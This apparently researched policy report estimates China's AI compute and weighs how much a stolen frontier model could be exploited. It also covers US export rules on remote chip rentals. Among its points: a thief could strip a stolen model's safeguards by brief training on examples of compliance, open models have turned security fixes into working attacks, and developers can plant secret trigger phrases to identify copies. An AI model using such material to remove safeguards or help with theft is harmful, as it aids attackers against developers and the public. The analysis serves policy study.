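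Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives shares of AI compute by location instead of ownership. It estimated in October 2026, from customs records, that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the shares at 75 and 15 per cent. It covered only AI supercomputers, so the lower Chinese share in the newer estimate does not by itself show a decline.

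A reader of ChinaTalk's count pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). An H100 performs about 2 petaflops with 8-bit operations and 1 petaflop with 16-bit ones, so the official total is worth about 800,000 H100e if it refers to 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit ones. The quoted figure doesn't specify which. It is also unclear which chips the government includes and whether they all have to be running. The 16-bit reading is fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million inside China, but with so much undefined, that could easily be a coincidence.

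### Bringing the count up to December 2026

Erich Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. Each B300 equals roughly 2.5 H100e, so his central figure is about 800,000 H100e. He expected about 60 per cent of this computing power to come from legally imported H200s and 25 per cent from Huawei chips made in China. The rest would come from smuggled chips and Huawei Ascends that proxies had illegally ordered from foreign factories.

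Most of the H200s do not seem to have reached China. The think tank IFP reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 new ones by early March, then halted production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. Nvidia later resumed production, but it sold perhaps 70,000 to 96,000 chips under license in the quarter to October and then stopped shipping.

A rough update can replace the forecast's H200s with those sales. ChinaTalk expected Huawei to make 300,000 to 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, worth 230,000 to 460,000 H100e. Smuggling might have added between 120,000 H100e, about what Grunewald's forecast allows, and 310,000, if it continued at its 2025 pace. Together these would bring the 1.8 million H100e inside China to between 2.2 and 2.7 million in December 2026. The update omits chips from AMD and the smaller Chinese designers, as well as the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.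 Those H200s would raise the total to around 3 million if they exist and Beijing lets them in.

The customs data give some reason to doubt these figures. A tenth of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would be 2 million, which fits the estimates. But Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, which implies a world stock of around 50 million by the end of 2026. A tenth of that would be 5 million. Either China's share has fallen by about half, or China is getting chips by a route the estimates miss. A falling share seems more likely, since Epoch AI had already found the Chinese-owned share declining before 2026.

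### What the H20 is worth

The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, so 1.5 million H20s add only 224,000 H100e to the count. They can be equivalent to many more H100s when used to run a model.

To produce the next fragment of text, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and perform about two operations with each. It can serve several requests in one pass, reading the weights once but repeating the arithmetic for every request. It reads and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. For a model with *N* weights of one byte each, serving *n* requests at once, a pass takes about

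$$t = \max\left(\frac{N}{W},\ \frac{2Nn}{P}\right)$$

seconds, where *W* is the speed of the memory in bytes per second and *P* is the number of 8-bit operations per second. The H20's memory delivers about 4 trillion bytes per second and the H100's about 3.35 trillion. The H20 performs about 300 trillion operations per second and the H100 about 2,000 trillion.

When a chip handles only a few requests at once, memory speed is the limit, and the H20 is about 20 per cent faster than the H100. The H20's arithmetic speed becomes its limit at around 37 requests, and the H100 overtakes it at about 45. With several hundred requests, the H100 is between six and seven times as fast, which is the ratio that H100e assumes. China's H20s could therefore do the work of between 224,000 and 1.8 million H100s. The top of that range is probably too high, because operators group requests together to save money.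 But the formula leaves out the record of each conversation, and having to keep rereading that record favours the H20.

H100e overstates the performance of Huawei's chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* cites figures that put the 910C close to the H100 and far above the H20 in arithmetic, but behind both in memory speed. H100e understates Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which can do 4-bit arithmetic at about twice their 8-bit speed, and many models perform nearly as well at that precision. China gets access to Blackwell chips mostly by smuggling and renting them.

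The links between chips also matter. ChinaTalk compares two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each, one with 1.55 million chips and the other with 7 million weaker ones. It argues that only the first could train the next generation of frontier models, because the second would lose too much time passing data between chips. A state that steals a model doesn't have to train it, so these delays are less of a handicap, although a large model still has to be split across several chips to run at all.

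### What depends on foreign consent

About 1.8 million H100e of ChinaTalk's total was inside China, and the US cannot recover it through regulation, whether or not the owners bought it legally. The other million was abroad. Most of that is rented from cloud companies, which can cancel Chinese customers' contracts or refuse to renew them. Some is in data centres that Chinese companies built for themselves, so cutting off access would probably require the host government's help.

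The installed base shrinks as chips fail, but neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI deducts dead chips. Epoch AI leaves them in because AI hardware lasts for several years and recent sales are much larger than older ones. The gap between recent and older sales is smaller in China, whose stock is growing more slowly than the world's, and it would be smaller still if tighter controls kept new chips out. But even if all of the oldest chips, the A100s and A800s, had already failed, the count inside China would fall by only about 100,000 H100e.

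Smuggled chips, which supply about a quarter of the computing power inside China, are harder to repair. Zakaria notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of them, and that it is unclear how well other engineers could. If 5 per cent of all chips fail permanently each year, and the lack of support doubles that rate for the 452,000 H100e that smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025, China would lose about 130,000 of its 2.2 million H100e in a year. Its own models trail the American frontier by about six months, and in that time it would lose about 65,000 H100e, less than Huawei has at Horinger alone.

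## Working out what a stolen model needs, and for how long it is worth having

Whether China's 2.2 to 2.7 million H100e would be enough to exploit a stolen model depends on the model's size and on what the thief wants to do with it. American developers do not publish the sizes of their leading models, so an analyst has to start from a model of known size and then try larger ones. One such model is Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral (2026) released on 5 November for anyone to download. The same arithmetic applies to a stolen model.

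### Fitting the model into memory

Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights, but it uses only 52 billion of them to produce any one token (a word or a piece of a word). It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights sit in many small sub-networks, and it uses only a few of these for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may use different sub-networks.

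At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, the model fills 1,050 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 14 H100s. Chips usually come in servers of eight, so a thief would use two servers, with 1,280 gigabytes in total. A single server of eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, which is just enough. This is consistent with Mistral's statement that the 8-bit version of the model's predecessor, which has 675 billion weights, runs on one server of eight H200s. Storing the weights at 4 bits would halve the memory, with some loss of quality, and let Mistral Large 4 run on one server of H100s.

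The two H100 servers have 230 gigabytes left over. This space is needed for context, a record of each conversation that lets the model generate each new token without reprocessing the whole text. The size of the record depends on the model's design. If each token takes up 100 kilobytes, a conversation of 20,000 tokens (about 15,000 words) takes up 2 gigabytes, and the servers can hold 115 such conversations at once. Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens, but the servers could hold only two conversations of that length.

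### Generating text and reading prompts

The formula used earlier for China's H20s needs two changes here. It has to include the time the chips spend reading the record of each conversation, and it should count arithmetic only for the active weights. The chips still have to read the whole model, because a batch of a hundred or more conversations (run through the model in the same pass) calls on nearly every expert. With *c* chips and *n* conversations, one pass takes about

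$$t = \max\left(\frac{M + nK}{cW},\ \frac{2An}{cP}\right)$$

seconds. *M* is the size of the model in bytes, *K* the size of one conversation's record and *A* the number of active weights. As before, *W* is a chip's memory speed and *P* its arithmetic speed.

When 16 H100s serve 115 conversations at once, reading from memory takes 24 milliseconds per pass and the arithmetic takes 0.4. The arithmetic units are idle more than 98 per cent of the time, so faster ones would make no difference. The chips complete about 42 passes a second, which produces 4,800 tokens a second, or 300 per chip.

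Processing a prompt is different because all of its tokens are available from the start. The chips can work on them together, reading each weight once for thousands of tokens. For a 20,000-token prompt on the same two servers, reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 65 milliseconds, so arithmetic speed is the limit.

Large installations generate much more text per chip than small ones. A group of 64 H100s needs only one copy of the weights, just as a group of 16 does, and can use the rest of its memory for conversations. It has room for 2,035 conversations at once, eighteen times as many as the smaller group, and each chip's output rises to about 1,300 tokens a second.

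Real installations fall short of these speeds, largely because chips wait for data from one another. If they reach 40 per cent of these speeds, an H100 in a large group can generate about 500 tokens a second or read about 7,700. Mistral's prices suggest this rate of generation is plausible. It charges $2.10 per million generated tokens, so a chip producing 500 a second would earn about $33,000 in a year, close to the H100's release price of $34,000. With conversations of 5,000 tokens instead of 20,000, the same chip could generate about 2,000 tokens a second.

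This makes China's H20s more useful to a thief. When the earlier comparison counted every weight as active, the H20 fell behind the H100 once a batch exceeded about 45 requests. With Mistral Large 4 and conversations of 20,000 tokens, memory speed limits both chips at any batch size, and the H20 generates text about 20 per cent faster. This supports the upper part of the estimate that the H20 fleet is equivalent to between 224,000 and 1.8 million H100s, at least for generating text. The H20 still reads prompts at only 15 per cent of the H100's speed. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to compare each new token with the earlier ones, which in some designs is enough to make the H100 faster again.

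### Four uses of a stolen model

The leading closed models may be several times larger than Mistral Large 4. At 8 bits per weight, a model with 3 trillion weights would need at least 38 H100s, or five servers in practice, and one with 10 trillion would need 125 H100s, or sixteen servers. The table gives the computing power needed for four kinds of use, and shows further training and national service at two scales each. The fourth column assumes a model ten times the size of Mistral Large 4 that needs ten times as many chips for the same output. The last column compares each requirement with the low estimate of the number of chips in China.

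| Use | Assumptions | H100e, Mistral Large 4 | H100e, model ten times larger | Share of 2.2 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking or intelligence team | 100 people with ten sessions each | 40 | 400 | Under 0.02% |
| Further training: removing safeguards | A short training run | 20 to 200 | 200 to 2,000 | Under 0.1% |
| Further training: adding abilities | 10 trillion tokens of practice in a month | 11,000 | 110,000 | 0.5 to 5% |
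| National service: chatbot | 100 million users, 10,000 tokens each a day | 17,000 to 70,000 | 170,000 to 700,000 | 0.8 to 32% |
| National service: all AI use | 140 trillion tokens a day | 500,000 | 5 million | 23 to 230% |
| AI research | 10,000 agents, ten chips each for experiments | 100,000 | 130,000 | 5 to 6% |

The size of the hacking team comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. Adapting categories from the research organisation RAND, Dean describes a standard operation by a state-backed group as about 100 people working for a year. If each person runs ten sessions at once, the records take up 2,000 gigabytes and the whole installation fits on 40 H100s. A country that has millions of chips can supply 40, or even 400, despite export controls.

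Hacking with AI is also cheap. In October, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page described how GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, so a hundred would cost about as much as three H100s. A stolen model would have to be considerably better than GLM-5.3 to be worth stealing for this kind of work.

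The amount of work involved in further training varies widely. A thief that only wants to remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests can train it briefly on examples of compliance. Adjusting every weight takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 210 H100s for Mistral Large 4. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need little more hardware than running the model does.

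Adding new abilities takes much more computing power. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Generating 10 trillion tokens of attempts in a month would occupy about 7,700 H100s at 500 tokens a second each. Training on those tokens would take another 3,000, assuming six operations per active weight for each token and 40 per cent of the H100's 16-bit speed.

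Published training runs are of a similar size. According to NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* page, Mistral trained that model from scratch on 3,000 H200s. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which 1,900 H100s could perform in three months at the same 40 per cent utilisation. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, implies about 21,000 H100s over the same period.

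A national chatbot is the smallest use for which chips might run short. If 100 million people each receive 10,000 tokens a day and demand at the busiest hours is three times the average, the service needs about 70,000 H100e. Shorter conversations would reduce that to about 17,000.

Replacing the models behind all of China's AI services would take far more computing power. Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a news digest compiled by software, put Chinese use at 140 trillion tokens a day in April. That figure does not separate tokens models read from tokens they generate. If one in ten is generated, Mistral Large 4 would need about 320,000 H100e to generate them and 190,000 to read the rest, or about 510,000 in total. That is not far from Corvino's 431,000 H100e for China's present AI services, but the digest is a weak source and the one-in-ten split is a guess. If all the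 tokens were generated, the model would need over 3 million H100e.

A thief might not want to offer a stolen model to the public. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. He adds that the original developer could probably identify its model. For example, the developer might have trained the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, which it could then try on the suspect service. China has the chips to run a large service but would face the same risk of exposure.

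Research agents are programs that use the model to plan, write and test code with little supervision. An agent may keep 200,000 tokens of context, which takes up 20 gigabytes of memory, so a group of 64 H100s can run about 200 agents. Ten thousand agents would need around 3,000 H100s, and each would produce about 17 tokens a second. Their experiments would need far more chips, because AI research largely consists of training models and measuring the results. At ten chips per agent, the experiments would take 100,000 H100e. That number is arbitrary, because researchers can always use more chips, unlike a national service, which has a limited number of users. Every chip taken away from researchers means fewer experiments, so chip controls affect research more than its 5 or 6 per cent share suggests.

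Controls can therefore slow AI research and limit how widely China could deploy a very large model. They can also somewhat hinder heavy further training, if the model is large and the chips' owners are unwilling to give up other work. They cannot stop espionage, hacking or the removal of safeguards.

### The exploitation window

The exploitation window closes when the thief's alternatives catch up with the stolen model. These alternatives include open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models from the thief's own companies. Several 2026 estimates bear on how long that takes.

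Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months, but progress was faster early in 2026, with a gain of 6.6 points between mid-December and late April.

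The four-month figure still held in July. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, scored 157.3, a level that American models had passed in early March. But Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so the lag could be between about three and seven months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

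Lags are often longer for particular skills. On cyber tasks, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February on narrow cyber tasks, but only one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. CAISI, which evaluates AI for the US government, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. A stolen model's advantage may therefore last longest in extended hacking operations, which need few chips.

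Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It concluded that public benchmarks understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag would become nearly eight. The post acknowledges that the data are imperfect and that poor service from companies hosting open models may exaggerate the difference. In June, former White House AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

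Where a gap remains, it may matter less than it used to. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic made its money from. They say nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025.

The lead among frontier models changes much faster than these lags suggest. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that it has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for roughly a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A thief can therefore expect to hold the world's best model for about seven weeks. The stolen model can still be ahead of the thief's own alternatives for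 months afterwards, because the model that overtakes it is usually another closed American model, which the thief doesn't have either.

The timing of the theft also matters. The window starts to close when the developer finishes the model, so a thief that takes it before release gains time and one that takes it afterwards loses time. Getting the model to run well takes time too, and probably more on Huawei's chips than on Nvidia's. With the lag measured from the model's release,

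$$\text{window} = \text{lag} + \text{months before release} - \text{months to set up}$$

where the months before release are negative if the thief takes the model after its release. The table assumes one month to set up the model.

| Theft | Lag | Months before release | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released two months earlier; open models catch up in four months | 4 | −2 | 1 month |
| Stolen on the day of release; average Chinese lag | 7 | 0 | 6 months |
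| Stolen three months before release; private tests give the truer lag | 8 | 3 | 10 months |

A thief can also use a released model without stealing it, by paying for access through accounts in other names, so stealing it mainly frees the thief from the developer's safeguards, supervision and limits on use. An unreleased model has capabilities that the thief cannot buy. Banerjee thinks theft has decent value in that case, provided the model can speed up AI research.

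The stolen model's advantage shrinks throughout the window as the alternatives improve. Suppose the thief's monthly benefit is proportional to the model's lead, and the lead falls steadily to zero over six months. The thief then gets 31 per cent of the total benefit in the first month and 75 per cent in the first three. A control that takes effect after three months could affect only the remaining quarter. The benefit will be less concentrated at the start if the thief needs time to find uses for the model, or if its lead matters only above some threshold.

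Ten months is probably near the upper limit on how long a stolen general-purpose model is worth having. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year. By then, anyone with a good home computer can match the stolen model's performance without data-centre chips.

### Benefits that outlast the window

The thief can use the stolen model to improve its own models, and keep the improvement after the stolen one is out of date. The simplest method is distillation, which means training them on the stolen model's answers. CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers who distil from American models make faster and larger gains than they would alone, and that other Chinese developers can then distil from the improved models. A thief with the weights could do the same without needing accounts that the developer might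 block.

CNAS also points out that ordinary distillation spares China's own compute, because the American developer's chips produce the answers. A thief has to produce them itself, but chip controls could not prevent that either, because a trillion tokens of answers from Mistral Large 4 would take only about 800 H100s for a month, or 8,000 with a model ten times larger.

Using the model as a researcher could bring larger gains. Banerjee imagines a stolen model that makes AI research five times as fast. Over a six-month window the thief would do 30 months' worth of work, a gain of 24 months, but only if nothing else slowed it down. Experiments take up chip time however quickly the model thinks of them. Suppose that half of research time goes on experiments that cannot go faster without more chips, and that the model makes the other half five times as fast. The overall speed-up is then

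$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/5} \approx 1.67$$

and the gain over six months falls from 24 months to four. If tighter controls also took away a tenth of the compute for experiments from the first day, the speed-up would be about 1.53 and the gain just over three months. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly small loss of chips could reduce a lasting benefit. It would do so only if the thief could not make up the loss by taking chips from other users.

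The weights reveal less about how to build the next model. Banerjee argues that they show the architecture (the arrangement of the model's parts) and not much else. A reader of his post replied that they might also reveal some of the training data. However, intruders who can take the weights have probably taken research secrets too, and those may stay valuable for longer. A later RAND report on such secrets notes that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved repeatedly between 2012 and 2023 as methods improved. A thief that learns a better method can do more with all its chips, including those it buys after the stolen model is obsolete.

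### Compute in published theft scenarios

Most published work on model theft is about preventing it, and little of it covers what the thief would run the model on. RAND (2024), in its study of securing model weights, lists only two things an attacker needs to abuse a stolen model. One is the architecture, which the attacker may be able to infer from the weights. The other is compute for inference, which RAND estimates costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

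That assumes the thief can simply buy compute, which is reasonable for a small team. RAND estimates that a million tokens would cost up to $5, and Mistral now charges less than half that for text from a trillion-weight model. But cost per token doesn't measure capacity. At RAND's upper price, 140 trillion tokens a day would cost $700 million, and no supplier could provide that many to a thief that was short of chips.

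In *AI 2027*, China steals a model called Agent-2 from the leading American company. In the supplement, Dean puts the theft in early 2027, when China is about six months behind, and expects Washington to find out within a month. On the assumptions used for the six-month window, China would have had almost a third of the benefit by then. The scenario is mainly about AI research, where extra chips matter most. Agent-2 and its successor speed up research at the American company until most of the work is automated and progress is ten times as fast.

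Dean models a scenario in which the American company responds to the theft by improving its security, first alone and then with government help. He expects protection against the most capable states to take about twelve months of top-priority work. In the same scenario, China has merged its AI companies into a single national effort, centred in one development zone by mid-2027. A state that had done this could assign chips to a stolen model without having to persuade Alibaba or Tencent to give up theirs.

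## Estimating the effect of cutting remote access

The United States cannot take back the chips inside China, but it has some power over the million or so H100e that Chinese companies use in other countries. Until November 2026 those companies had good reason to think renting them was legal. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that export controls did not cover selling computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user, as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

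BIS wrote those opinions long before it controlled AI chips. After its October 2023 rule, a Chinese company could not legally buy an H100 anywhere in the world, but it could apparently rent thousands of them in Malaysia. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned in May 2025 that training models for Chinese companies in data centres abroad was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons use. The warning calls for further checks but does not ban such training.

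BIS now says that the 2023 rule already required a licence to supply a data centre if a Chinese company was the remote user of more than half its computing power. It has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Even if BIS is right, it did not stop the rentals, so the compute was still available to China.

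### Who rents, and where

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. It reports that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of the capacity on five- to seven-year contracts.

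ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* examined the overseas sites with likely Chinese tenants in Epoch AI's data and found 94 per cent of their compute in three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam. DayOne runs two of the Johor data centres and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. DayOne gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a single customer, which it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance.

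Chinese companies also wanted to own chips abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. In early November, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent.

### How much they rent

| Estimate | Rented compute, H100e | Share of Chinese compute |
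|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, end of 2025 | 1.03 million | Over a third |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million, in large clusters | About a fifth |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 32% |

The Institute for Progress (IFP) published its study in October, before the new rule. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the study, puts China's total at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 8.8 million at the end of 2027. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* also reports the forecast of roughly a third.

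The estimates of rented compute agree more closely than the estimates of total compute. By IFP's figures, China has 3.6 million H100e inside the country. ChinaTalk's new figures imply close to 5 million, if the 1.2 million H100e that China rents is about a fifth of its total. Both are well above the earlier estimate of 2.2 to 2.7 million, which left out the smaller Chinese chip designers and may have missed some smuggling. If the higher totals are right, cutting remote access would remove a smaller share of China's compute.

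The figure for rented computing power could also be too low. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that the sites in Johor and Batam added about 700,000 H100e between January and October. Adding that to its estimate for the end of 2025 would give 1.7 million. Perhaps the earlier estimate was too high, or some of the new chips are not yet in use.

Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses supply to put a ceiling on how much computing power Chinese customers could rent from American cloud companies. Those companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022, and King subtracts the share used by American AI developers. The ceiling is very high because most of the remainder serves customers who have nothing to do with China. The 1.2 million from ChinaTalk's newer model is a reasonable working figure for late 2026, though ChinaTalk calls its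 numbers illustrative.

### The rule of 19 November

BIS controls the chips rather than licensing rentals directly. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to covered companies. Covered companies are those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. A supplier also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data centre. The rule also covers access through an intermediary, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that it applies when a data centre's chips train models for a covered company.

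The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96$$

and the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the limit. The limit for H200s is the same. National Law Review calculates that it takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import more than twice as much without a licence.

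BIS adds together the computing power that all covered companies receive at a data centre, so ten Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit. It also counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources and workloads as a single whole, even if they are connected only digitally, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

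To show that it does not know of a violation, a chip supplier must find out how the data centre screens its own customers, including whether covered persons directly or indirectly own or control them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier does know of a violation, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. A data centre also needs a licence to start using its existing chips for covered customers above the threshold, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

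The licence requirement has one exception, which applies if the data centre provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" (one that ranks, filters or suggests products or content) and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Generating new content does not qualify.

Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, whatever their use. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. They must still comply with the data-centre rule, so Oracle could import chips to Batam, Indonesia, without this licence but could not rent a large cluster there to Tencent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates as well.

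Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), BIS issued guidance on 1 December that set the deadline at 17 February 2027, and it promised to review applications case by case. Operators that continue without permission face "future export restrictions".

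That threat will work better on some operators than on others. A large American cloud company needs a steady supply of new chips and has many other customers. If DayOne could neither obtain a licence nor use the recommender exception, dropping its main customer would cost it more than two-thirds of its revenue. It might instead keep the customer and do without new chips for a while, though that would break American law if BIS's reading is correct.

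### What is left to tighten

The most important remaining decision is how many licences to grant. BIS has not listed the factors it will consider. ChinaTalk's model makes the rule's effect depend on its legal scope, the share of applications BIS approves and leakage through intermediaries. A simple way to combine them is

$$R_{\text{stopped}} = R \times q \times (1-a) \times (1-l)$$

where *R* is the rented compute, *q* the share within the rule's scope, *a* the share of that which BIS licenses and *l* the share of the remainder that continues illegally. ChinaTalk estimates that the scope covers nearly all of the visible rented compute used for frontier work. The table assumes 95 per cent, with leakage of 20 per cent and 1.2 million H100e of rentals. The leakage figure is a guess. In the third row, BIS also reads the recommender exception broadly enough to shelter 40 per cent of all the rented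 compute.

| What BIS would do without a theft | Stopped anyway, H100e | Gross loss from refusing all licences and closing the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every licence | 912,000 | None |
| License a quarter | 684,000 | 228,000 |
| License a quarter, with a broad exception | 396,000 | 516,000 |
| License three-quarters | 228,000 | 684,000 |

The penalty for a theft is therefore largest if BIS would otherwise have been lenient, because BIS has nothing left to withhold if it is already refusing everything. The losses could more than double by the end of 2027 if Chinese demand for rented chips grows as IFP forecast, because BIS would also be refusing access to data centres that have not been built yet.

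ChinaTalk estimates that for each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops, China would reach a given level of frontier compute a little over a month later by the end of 2028. At that rate, the gross losses in the table would delay China by between zero and six or seven months. These delays would build up over two years, whereas a stolen model is unlikely to be worth having for more than about ten months.

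The recommender exception is hard to police because an operator cannot easily tell from outside what a customer is running. TikTok needs enormous computing power to choose videos, but the same chips can train a language model. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 licences, warned that a broad reading of the exception would leave an enormous loophole. BIS could narrow the definition or require inspections.

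Lowering the threshold would deny China very little. To replace 1.2 million H100e with rentals just below the limit, Chinese companies would need nearly 1,600 unconnected data centres, and a large training run could not use chips scattered in this way. A small team could use such rentals, since the 757 H100s permitted at one site are enough to run 47 copies of Mistral Large 4, but a state that stole a model could easily find that many chips at home.

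Hidden ownership is a bigger problem. A company in Singapore can rent chips for a Chinese developer without revealing its customer, and the authorities suspect Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, of diverting chips. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* supports a broader know-your-customer system, in which cloud companies would verify who is using their servers and report it to the US government. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have proposed something similar. Such a system would mainly reduce *l* in the formula, and only slowly, because investigators have to trace each owner.

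### Data centres in the United States

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because it regulates exports and transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor can still try to rent servers in the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

American clouds could absorb much of the displaced work. A complete refusal would stop 912,000 H100e, about 6 per cent of what these clouds hold worldwide, although much of their capacity is committed to other customers. If they replaced half of the 228,000 H100e lost in the table's second row, the marginal denial would fall to 114,000 H100e. Closing the gap for rentals in the United States would deny little today if few Chinese companies rent there, but it would keep them from moving there as BIS restricts rentals elsewhere.

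The Carnegie Endowment says they probably use American data centres to some extent, though information is scarce. It thinks they prefer third countries because the US government has more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence at home. That is also an argument for leaving the gap open, since work that moved from Malaysia to Virginia would be easier to watch, and a court order or new rule could shut it down quickly.

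A ban would need firmer legal authority. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress's permission to regulate remote access, but then issued the November rule without that permission. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether existing law authorises every part of the rule. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items. This would probably include rentals of chips in the United States, because those chips are also subject to export regulations.

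VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that the House passed the bill in January 2026. It has not become law, and it will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Enacting it would make the rule harder for operators to challenge in court, which matters most for companies like DayOne that would lose a great deal by complying. Enactment would not by itself remove any compute.

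### How China and the industry have responded

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of the company's next models. Alibaba warned that it might have to change some of its plans for data centres abroad. The effect will differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware.

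Reuters reported on 26 November that the developer Zhipu was behind schedule with GLM-5.5, which it had been expected to release that month. One source said the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the rule had been in force for only a week, and existing providers have until February to get a licence, so the rule is unlikely to be the only cause of the delay. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

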